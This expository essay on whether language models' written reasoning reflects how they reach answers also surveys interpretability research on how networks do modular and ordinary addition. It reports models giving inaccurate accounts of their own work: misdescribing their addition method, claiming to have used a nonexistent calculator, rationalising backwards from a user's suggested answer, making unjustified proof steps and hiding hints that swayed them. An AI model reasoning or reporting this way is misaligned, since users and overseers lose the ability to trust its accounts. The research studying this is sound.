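A language model often states its reasoning along with an answer or a proof, either while working towards the answer (a "chain of thought") or afterwards, when someone asks how it got there. If a mathematician uses this reasoning only as an argument for the answer, it just has to be valid. But a mathematician who wants to know how the model found the answer, and whether the same procedure will work on the next problem, needs the reasoning to describe accurately what produced the answer.

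A model can give a valid proof of its answer that doesn't describe how it reached that answer. Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers. The model may simply recall 2,500 from its training data, yet write a valid proof that pairs 1 with 99, 3 with 97 and so on, making 25 pairs that each add up to 100. Another model might write that the first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, so the fiftieth should be 50². If it did extrapolate from the pattern, this account is accurate, but it isn't a proof.

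### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Inside the network, they found two calculations running side by side. One estimates the size of the sum, treating the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60 and arriving at a total near 92. The other works like a memorised table of one-digit sums: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they settle the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Nothing in the traced calculation carries a 1. (Other networks add in other ways, including one based on sines and cosines.)

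The units of a network are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using 30 million simpler units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. To see what a feature responds to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when the feature was active. For example, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 looks like an entry in the table of last digits. They then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, and kept the strongest links. When they traced the answer again in the conversation where the model explained its reasoning, they found the same features contributing to it.

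Because the imitation is imperfect, a traced path is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers at Anthropic changed the original model's internal activity and observed how its answer changed. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although by the same logic 6 + 6 should have led to 92. The features therefore don't work as neatly as the description suggests.

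The model also used the last-digit table on text that contains no sums. It had to predict the year of publication, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that the model's account of how it added 36 and 59 is wrong because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, while its explanations imitate the ones people write. The explanation, which describes carrying the one, is a valid proof that 36 + 59 = 95, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how well the model adds longer numbers. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but the model actually combines a rough estimate with a last digit, which may not be enough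 to identify a longer sum. For example, 20 numbers between 9,100 and 9,300 end in 5.

Reasoning written before the answer can be inaccurate too. In one problem the model had to find √0.64, and the tracing confirmed that it took the square root of 64. In another it needed cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the tracing showed no sign of a real calculation.

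In a third problem, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 ÷ 5. (The true value is about 0.755 in radians and 0.921 in degrees.) Tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model's stated calculation changed to match, whereas in the square root problem it reached 8 whatever the user suggested. Anyone can test a model by changing the suggested answer, since this needs no access to the network.

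These examples show that a model's account can be inaccurate, but not how often. The group estimated that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and it chose its published examples from those successes.

### Unjustified steps on Putnam problems

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for inaccurate reasoning using only the text the models wrote. The researchers gave six models 215 Putnam competition problems whose answers are hard to guess, and kept only the solutions with a correct final answer. An AI judge then answered eight yes-or-no questions about individual steps, such as whether the step makes an obviously invalid deduction and whether the model ever admits it. The researchers checked the flagged solutions by hand.

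One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried a single combination, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there is no solution for any n ≥ 2. The conclusion is correct, but it needs an argument. For n ≥ 3, one can show that b must be even, then a, then c. Halving all three gives a smaller solution, and this can't go on for ever. A similar argument with 3 in place of 2 deals with n = 2. In another solution, the same model used the formula for a geometric series to conclude that 2 + 4 + 8 + … equals −2, and still reached the right final answer.

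Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a shortcut of this kind in 13 of its 69 correct solutions, and in 5 of 114 when it reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek's V3 did so in 3 of 81, and its R1, which is trained to reason at length, in 2 of 172. Two models from Alibaba showed the same difference, though the paper's totals for them are inconsistent. Arcuschin and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds.

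An invalid step could be an honest mistake, and the text might still accurately record the bad reasoning. To test this, the group showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own solutions in separate conversations. It labelled 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcuts illogical, along with 88 of the other 1,240 steps. So it can usually identify the flaw, though this doesn't prove it did so while writing the solution.

The shortcuts also tend to recur. When the model tried each of the 13 affected problems twice more, 17 of the 26 new solutions contained a shortcut, and only 5 of those 17 reached the correct answer. Grading only the final answers would miss the shortcuts in those five, but a referee who read the solutions could catch them.

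### Hints that models use without mentioning

A model may also leave out something that influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 test of this by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion or an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's stated reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

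Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions from many subjects. The rates at which the models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a later model from the company that made R1, had the highest rate, which suggests that low rates are not inevitable. But the rates depend on how mentions are identified, and three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. A mathematician who receives only a polished solution may therefore miss an influence that the working would have revealed.

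Most of the questions were not mathematical, but mathematicians give hints of this kind whenever they tell a model what answer they expect. They should leave out the expected answer if they want the model's result to count as independent evidence.

Some hints are too complicated for a model to use without mentioning them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models graduate-level science questions that each model could already answer correctly, with hints pointing to a wrong option. A simple hint named the option, while a complex one gave a rule, such as modular arithmetic, that the model had to work out. With simple hints, GPT-5.5 chose the wrong option without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that option with no hint. With complex hints, the difference was 5 points for GPT-5.5 and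 close to zero for most of the other models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but nearly always said so.

This is encouraging for hard mathematics, where a model may be unable to do a calculation without writing it out. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model is unable to work out the hint silently or is just less inclined to follow a hint after reasoning about it. Which problems are hard also depends on the model. When hints required multiplying large numbers, writing out the steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points and Opus 4.8's by at most 12, so Opus can do most of that work without writing anything down.

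In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast by reading the internal activity of two large models. On easy exam questions, they could identify the final answer from this activity long before the text revealed it, so the models wrote much of their reasoning after settling on an answer. On difficult science questions, they found signs of genuine reasoning.

### Deleting steps and planting errors

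One direct test of whether a written step matters is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies this test to 16 models. For most general-purpose models, the answer usually stayed the same. OpenAI's o4-mini, which is trained to reason, depended on its steps much more. On five of six tasks, removing a step changed its answer in 74% to 88% of cases. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the step, since the model may be able to work out the missing step from the others.

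Planting an error avoids some of this ambiguity. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions, changed one step (a 2 to a 7, for example), deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On school mathematics problems, the small model Gemma-2-9B silently ignored the error 94.5% of the time, explicitly corrected it 1.6% of the time and followed it to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it followed the error 40.9% of the time. The written steps had more influence on the answer when the problems were harder. Jia and Mu point out that the test measures whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal calculation.

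Models trained to reason recover better from errors inserted into their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the reasoning of nine such models on 600 olympiad problems that all nine had solved. The models usually reached the right answer even after a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning lowered their accuracy, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which have no mathematical content but tend to come before a correction.

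It is hard to tell which steps in a model's reasoning affect its answer just by reading them. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time made no difference to the answer, but the second time it found a sign error in the position of a point, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that saw only the text were poor at picking out the important steps, especially in solutions that reached the correct answer.

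Tests that edit the text may also exaggerate how much a model relied on its original steps, because the model can read the edited version and adapt to it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared two kinds of change in artificial puzzles where a small model had to follow a chain of facts. Editing a step changed the answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. Changing only the model's internal activity at that step did so in 76.9%.

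None of these experiments can establish that an answer is correct, because how much a model relies on a proof does not show whether the proof is valid. Recovering from planted errors is a good sign for reliability, but the model's own errors may be harder for it to detect.

### Asking the question in reverse

Checking for consistency can expose a wrong answer directly. Arcuschin and colleagues gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions, such as whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X, and asked each question in a separate conversation. They excluded pairs where the same answer could be right both times.

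In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. It correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, but incorrectly answered no to the second in 126 of 200. In the published example, it justified the first answer by arguing that India is in the northern hemisphere, and the second by arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. By the study's criteria, 13.5% of question pairs showed this kind of bias for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Some contradictions may arise because the wording leads the model to recall different facts, but in others the model used the same facts and changed its argument.

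A mathematician can adapt the test by asking for a proof of a statement in one conversation and a proof of its negation in another. If the model supplies both, the mathematician knows before reading them that at least one is wrong. If the model consistently supports one side, it may still be repeating a mistake.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a model's stated reasoning is more useful for discounting answers than for certifying them. An absurd step is a good reason to reject an argument, but reasoning that looks sensible may leave out what actually produced the answer.

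## Working out the procedure inside a network

If a model's own account of its method is unreliable, researchers can try to work out the method from the network's weights and internal activity, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Much of this work uses arithmetic, because the answers are easy to check and researchers already know several procedures the network might have learned.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

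In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which becomes 17. The network has one layer of attention, which combines information from different places in the input, followed by a layer of 512 neurons. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it could add the rest almost perfectly.

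According to Nanda and colleagues, the network first turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a gets the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. Adding 1 to a therefore increases the angle by k/113 of a full turn. With k = 14, the number 70 gets the angle 242.1° and 60 gets 156.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, the angle for 17.

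The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For 70 and 60 this gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) ≈ 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity then gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w_k(a + b − c)). If c is correct, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest possible.

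With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well as the correct one. The 113 candidates are evenly spaced around the circle, so the two on either side of the correct answer are 3.2° away from it and score 0.998. With k = 14 these neighbours are 9 and 25, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of the 113 in a full turn. A small error in the calculation could make either of them score higher than 17.

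Other frequencies put the candidates in a different order around the circle. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely adds up the scores from five frequencies, with these results for 70 + 60:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
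| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The strongest wrong answers are 33 and 1, which tie at 2.59, so the correct answer now leads by about 2.4 instead of 0.002. (The table weights the frequencies equally, while the real network gives some more weight than others.)

### Periodic weights, a formula and deletions

The first clue to this method was a repeating pattern. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and shows how strong each wave is. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the weights that encode the 113 inputs, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The activity of individual neurons also rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. These patterns are strong evidence that the network uses waves, but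 they don't show what it does with them.

The group then checked whether the proposed formula matched the network's scores. For every pair of inputs and every candidate answer, about 1.4 million combinations, they compared the actual score with a weighted sum of the five cosines. The formula explained 95% of the variance, meaning that the squared errors totaled 5% of the scores' squared deviations from their average. They also found the intermediate quantities, the sine and cosine of w_k(a + b), in the neurons' activity, with a fit of 93% to 98%.

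A formula can fit well without describing what the network relies on, so the group's last test was to delete parts of the computation and measure the loss, the penalty that training reduces. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Deleting the five sines and five cosines from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

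Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method. Each used three or four frequencies, mostly different from those of the other networks. The general description therefore applies to each network, but researchers have to work out the details again every time.

Knowing the method also let researchers see it forming before test scores improved. The network memorized its training examples within about 1,400 passes through them, then did badly on new pairs for thousands more. During that time the five frequencies were already growing stronger inside it. The score on new pairs improved suddenly only later, when the network lost what it had memorized.

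### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock algorithm and reported that similar networks can add differently. These networks also place numbers on circles, but they take the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

A clock face shows how this can work. The points halfway between 2 and 4 and halfway between 1 and 5 both lie in the direction of 3. The point halfway between 9 and 9 is 9, directly opposite 3. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 3 and 9. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum by finding which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

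The method has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre too, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. The formula for the pizza score reflects this problem:

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock score. The first shrinks towards zero as the two numbers get closer to being opposite.

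Zhong and colleagues worked modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with k = 1, numbers 29 apart come close, and the first factor falls to 0.027. Their main example of a pizza network used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Frequency 17 is nearly useless for numbers 26 apart, frequency 3 for numbers 10 apart and frequency 44 for numbers 2 apart. Because these distances differ, each frequency can make up for the others. The complete network made no mistakes. Its accuracy was 91.4% when the group kept only the three circles, and 32.8% when they kept only one. A clock network was 100% accurate with three circles.

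Both complete networks gave the right answer every time, so equal accuracy does not imply the same algorithm. To tell the algorithms apart, the group compared the two formulas with the first network's scores after isolating each circle. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who tested only the clock formula might have taken the 75% as partial confirmation, but it came from the factor that the two formulas share.

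A second test measured how the scores changed after a nudge to the internal encoding of one input. In a pizza network, the scores depend only on the midpoint of the two encodings, so the same nudge to either input has the same effect, whereas in a clock network the effect of changing one input depends on the other input. On a scale where 100% means the effects of nudging each input always point the same way, the result was 99% for the pizza network and 33% for the clock network.

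The choice of algorithm seems to depend on the network's design. The clock algorithm multiplies quantities from the two inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can calculate easily. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the strength of attention, networks switched quite abruptly from the clock to the pizza. Many networks used neither algorithm. Of the single-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only about a third arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others placed them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

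### Are they really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks work the same way. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the shape each group's combined activity traced over every pair of inputs. The clock algorithm should produce a circle, because only the sum of the angles matters, while the pizza algorithm should produce a filled disc, because midpoints can fall anywhere inside the circle. Across hundreds of networks, both kinds mostly produced discs, as did the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

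*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same group, treats the clock and the pizza as two versions of one abstract algorithm that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10, though either remainder alone would leave several possibilities. There are no such remainders to use modulo a prime like 113, but each frequency does something similar by favouring candidates that are close together on its circle.

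They also prove a bound on how many frequencies a network needs if it picks them at random. For a modulus of 113, the bound implies that four frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of its own score. Six are enough for a modulus ten times larger. Because the requirement grows so slowly, one should expect to find only a handful of frequencies.

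The dispute is about the middle of the calculation, where the network combines its two inputs. All of these groups find numbers arranged on circles and a few frequencies that together single out the answer. The rest is unsettled, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still presents the clock as the established account of Nanda's network. Part of the disagreement is over how detailed a description must be before two networks count as using different algorithms. The details matter for predicting errors, because a network that relies on midpoints is weak on some pairs of inputs, unlike one that adds angles.

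When a network multiplies, researchers may miss a pattern because they look for it in the wrong way. An earlier study of networks trained to multiply modulo a prime reported that they used all frequencies, with no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses such a network with waves suited to multiplication, which amounts to listing the numbers as successive powers of one of them. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves remainder 5, as 12 does. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, called discrete logarithms, so the clock picture applies again. Researchers could find this because mathematicians have known about discrete logarithms for centuries. They might not know what to look for if a network used a method that nobody had thought of.

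### Showing that a network uses what it contains

In a language model, the parts involved in a sum also do many other things, so researchers need stronger evidence that they have found the right ones. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) explain why probing, the most common technique, is not enough. A probe is a small program trained to read some quantity, such as the last digit of a sum, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not use that information.

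To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activity and observe the effect. They can delete part of it, as Nanda and colleagues did, or replace it with its average over many problems. They can also copy activity from one problem into another, which is called activation patching. Suppose a model is working on 41 + 68, and a researcher replaces its activity at the first number with the activity recorded there during 27 + 68. If the model's preferred answer shifts from 109 towards 95, the replaced activity carries the first number in a form that the model uses.

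Interventions can mislead as well. Deleting a component may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use and break unrelated calculations. Replacing the component's output with its average reduces this risk. Deleting an important component may also have little effect if others do the same job, which can make it look irrelevant.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the clock algorithm in three language models with six to eight billion weights. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98%.

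They found that each model's encoding of a number is close to a combination of nine quantities. One is the number's size, and the other eight are the sine and cosine of its position on four circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A point that circles while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, so they call the pattern a generalized helix.

To add 27 and 68 on the circle that repeats every 10, add their angles, 252° and 288°. The sum is 540°, or 180° past a full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 97.2° and 244.8°, and they add up to 342°, the position of 95.

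Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching. They took a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activity at that number with the nine-quantity approximation of the activity for the right number. In GPT-J, this raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21 points. Copying in the real activity raised it by up to 8.34 points, so the approximation achieved about 86% of the full effect. An approximation that used powers of the number instead of circles achieved 37% of it.

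They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly copies the helices for the two numbers to the end of the problem, where the model writes its answer. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. With only 1% of the neurons active and the rest held at their averages, the model still got 80% of the problems right. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with values from their formula, the model did about 75% as well as with the real values.

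The step from two helices to one is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as Nanda's network, but they couldn't isolate that calculation, and they say Nanda and colleagues couldn't either. They also acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods working together, particularly in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer. On some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix fit less well than a general statistical summary with the same number of quantities.

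### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and reached a different conclusion. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division on problems the models answered correctly. For Llama3-8B, the model they describe in most detail, the numbers went up to 1,000.

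They first used patching to find the components that matter. When they replaced everything else in Llama3-8B with its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. During 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by some number. Each rule raises the scores of many wrong answers along with the right one, 158, but only 158 is raised by all the rules that apply. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

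The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a neuron counted as a match if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covers. They also chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons.

Deleting neurons gave more direct evidence. When the group deleted all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. Some accuracy remained because several rules contribute to each answer. Deleting neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than deleting the same number from rules that didn't apply.

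Llama3-8B had more applicable neurons, on average, for problems it got wrong than for problems it got right, so the models' mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, those neurons boosted the correct answer slightly less.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The measurements are largely compatible, because the helix describes how the model encodes numbers and the rules describe what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to even numbers has a pattern that repeats every 2 numbers, and one that responds to a last digit of 5 has a pattern that repeats every 10, so both patterns could come from the circles of the helix. Adding waves together can also produce a neuron that responds to a range such as 150 to 180. The procedure found in Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, which uses a rough estimate and a table of last digits, fits either description.

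Kantamneni and Tegmark believe that the models carry out one general algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues believe that the models use many separate rules and no algorithm, and that wave patterns in the number encoding are only part of the explanation. We can't yet tell which interpretation is right, because nobody has isolated the rotation step that would make the helix an algorithm. The answer matters for reliability because a general algorithm should work on any pair of numbers that the model can encode accurately, while a collection of rules may fail wherever training left the rules weak.

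Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that compact, general procedures and narrow rules exist side by side in the same network. A more recent result supports the existence of general procedures. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, for weekdays and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. But this mechanism divides into several parallel calculations, each ambiguous by itself, which resembles the rules Nikankin and colleagues describe. The finding is a reason to expect correct answers on new sums only if the model uses that mechanism for them.

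### Longer sums, and the distance to a research proof

Newer work studies harder arithmetic. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so for each digit it needs the carry from columns it hasn't written yet.

Wen and colleagues propose that the network estimates this carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The quantity for the hundreds column is therefore 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1 and gives the correct first digit, 6. A small error in the estimate would not change this digit, but if the true value were 1.98, the same error could push the estimate past 2 and make the digit one too high.

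The model's mistakes fit this account, since they are often off by one and cluster where the quantity is close to a whole number. When the model wrote a wrong digit, probes could also recover the correct one from the network's activity, and the group used such readings to detect and correct errors. The evidence comes mainly from probes and the pattern of mistakes, so it is less direct than the patching experiments on GPT-J. But an account like this helps judge reliability because it predicts which new problems the model is likely to get wrong.

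These examples involve only sums, in models far smaller than the ones that produce new mathematics. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (April 2026), a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic was still an open problem. Nobody can yet explain, step by step, how a network arrived at a research-level proof.

Scale is one obstacle. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain a network with one layer. GPT-J answers 27 + 68 with a single token, and the explanation of even that calculation has a gap in the middle. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used 130 billion tokens, each of which required its own calculation through a network.

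The experiments would also be harder to do in research mathematics. In arithmetic, a researcher can change 27 to 41 and know exactly how the answer should change, but it is hard to find a slightly different version of an open problem with a known and suitably different proof. The researchers also knew which quantities to look for in arithmetic, such as sines, remainders and carries. For an unfamiliar proof, they would first have to work out which ideas the network might be using, which is most of the work of understanding the proof.

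Narrower questions may be easier to answer. The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the cosine problem showed that researchers can test whether a particular fact influenced an answer without a complete explanation of how the model reached it. A similar test might show whether a prover relied on a lemma it cites, although the lemma would still need its own proof.

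## From an explanation of a network to a guarantee

The clock formula explained 95% of the variance in the scores of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The other 5% could still lead to a wrong answer. For 70 + 60, the formula scores the right answer about 2.4 points above the strongest wrong answer, so an unexplained error that lowered the right answer's score by 1.3 points and raised the wrong answer's by 1.3 would reverse the result. The 95% is an average over all the scores, so it doesn't rule out a few errors of that size.

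An accurate explanation of one part of a network can also miss a fault in another part. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, studied small transformers that researchers can convert into readable Python code. One of them had to label each number in a list with how often it occurs, and it labelled every list in a random test set correctly. For a list of seven 4s, the code correctly counts seven, but the program outputs 6 every time. No training example had 7 as an answer, so the program cannot output it.

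### A proved lower bound on accuracy

A guarantee would be a theorem such as "this network gives the right answer on at least 95% of these inputs". *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how to prove one. The theorem concerns one network with fixed weights, a stated set of inputs and an exact definition of a right answer. A program calculates a lower bound on the accuracy from the weights, and a general argument shows that the result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever network the program runs on. The proof consists of this argument and a record of the program's run.

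The simplest such program tries every input, a method called brute force. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 input pairs, so a computer can run the network on all of them and report its exact accuracy without anyone needing to understand the network. Lee and colleagues did this for their counting task after retraining five networks with added examples of larger counts. All five were right on all 335,922 lists of one to seven numbers drawn from six symbols, but this doesn't prove they are right on longer lists.

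Checking every input soon becomes impractical. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and a computer that tried a billion pairs per second would need about 3,000 years. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires some knowledge of how the network treats them.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible lists, so the group could try them all and compare each model's proved accuracy bound with its true accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models.

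Each network's attention gives every number in the list a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number goes up by 1. In the list 5, 9, 10, 3, the 10 gets about 77% of the total weight and the 9 about 22%. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights, so 10 gets the highest score.

The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. The effect of a 5 and a 9 together lies between the effects of two 5s and two 9s. If the network picks 10 from 5, 5, 10, 3 and from 9, 9, 10, 3, and from a few similar lists, it must also pick 10 from 5, 9, 10, 3. So the proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. (The last number needs separate treatment because the network produces its answer at that position.) The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of allowed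 values, so the group calls this the cubic proof.

Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so a proof can treat them as a group and assume the network always faces the worst of them. If the network might fail in that case, the proof counts the whole group as wrong. The researchers tried 100 variants of this approach, for a total of 102 proof strategies.

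| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy, averaged over 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter than cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The trick in the last row deals with worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose one part of a score is y and another is 10 − y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 10, but adding the separate minimums of the two parts gives 0. Moving the shared dependence on y into one of the parts before taking the minimums avoids this underestimate.

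The reduction in computation is much greater for longer lists. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about a billion trillion times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

Such a figure depends on which inputs it covers. The networks copy numbers below about 7 less reliably, but all four numbers are below 7 in only about one list in 7,000, so this hardly affects the overall accuracy. Someone who used only small numbers would need a separate bound.

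### Why unexplained noise loosens the bound

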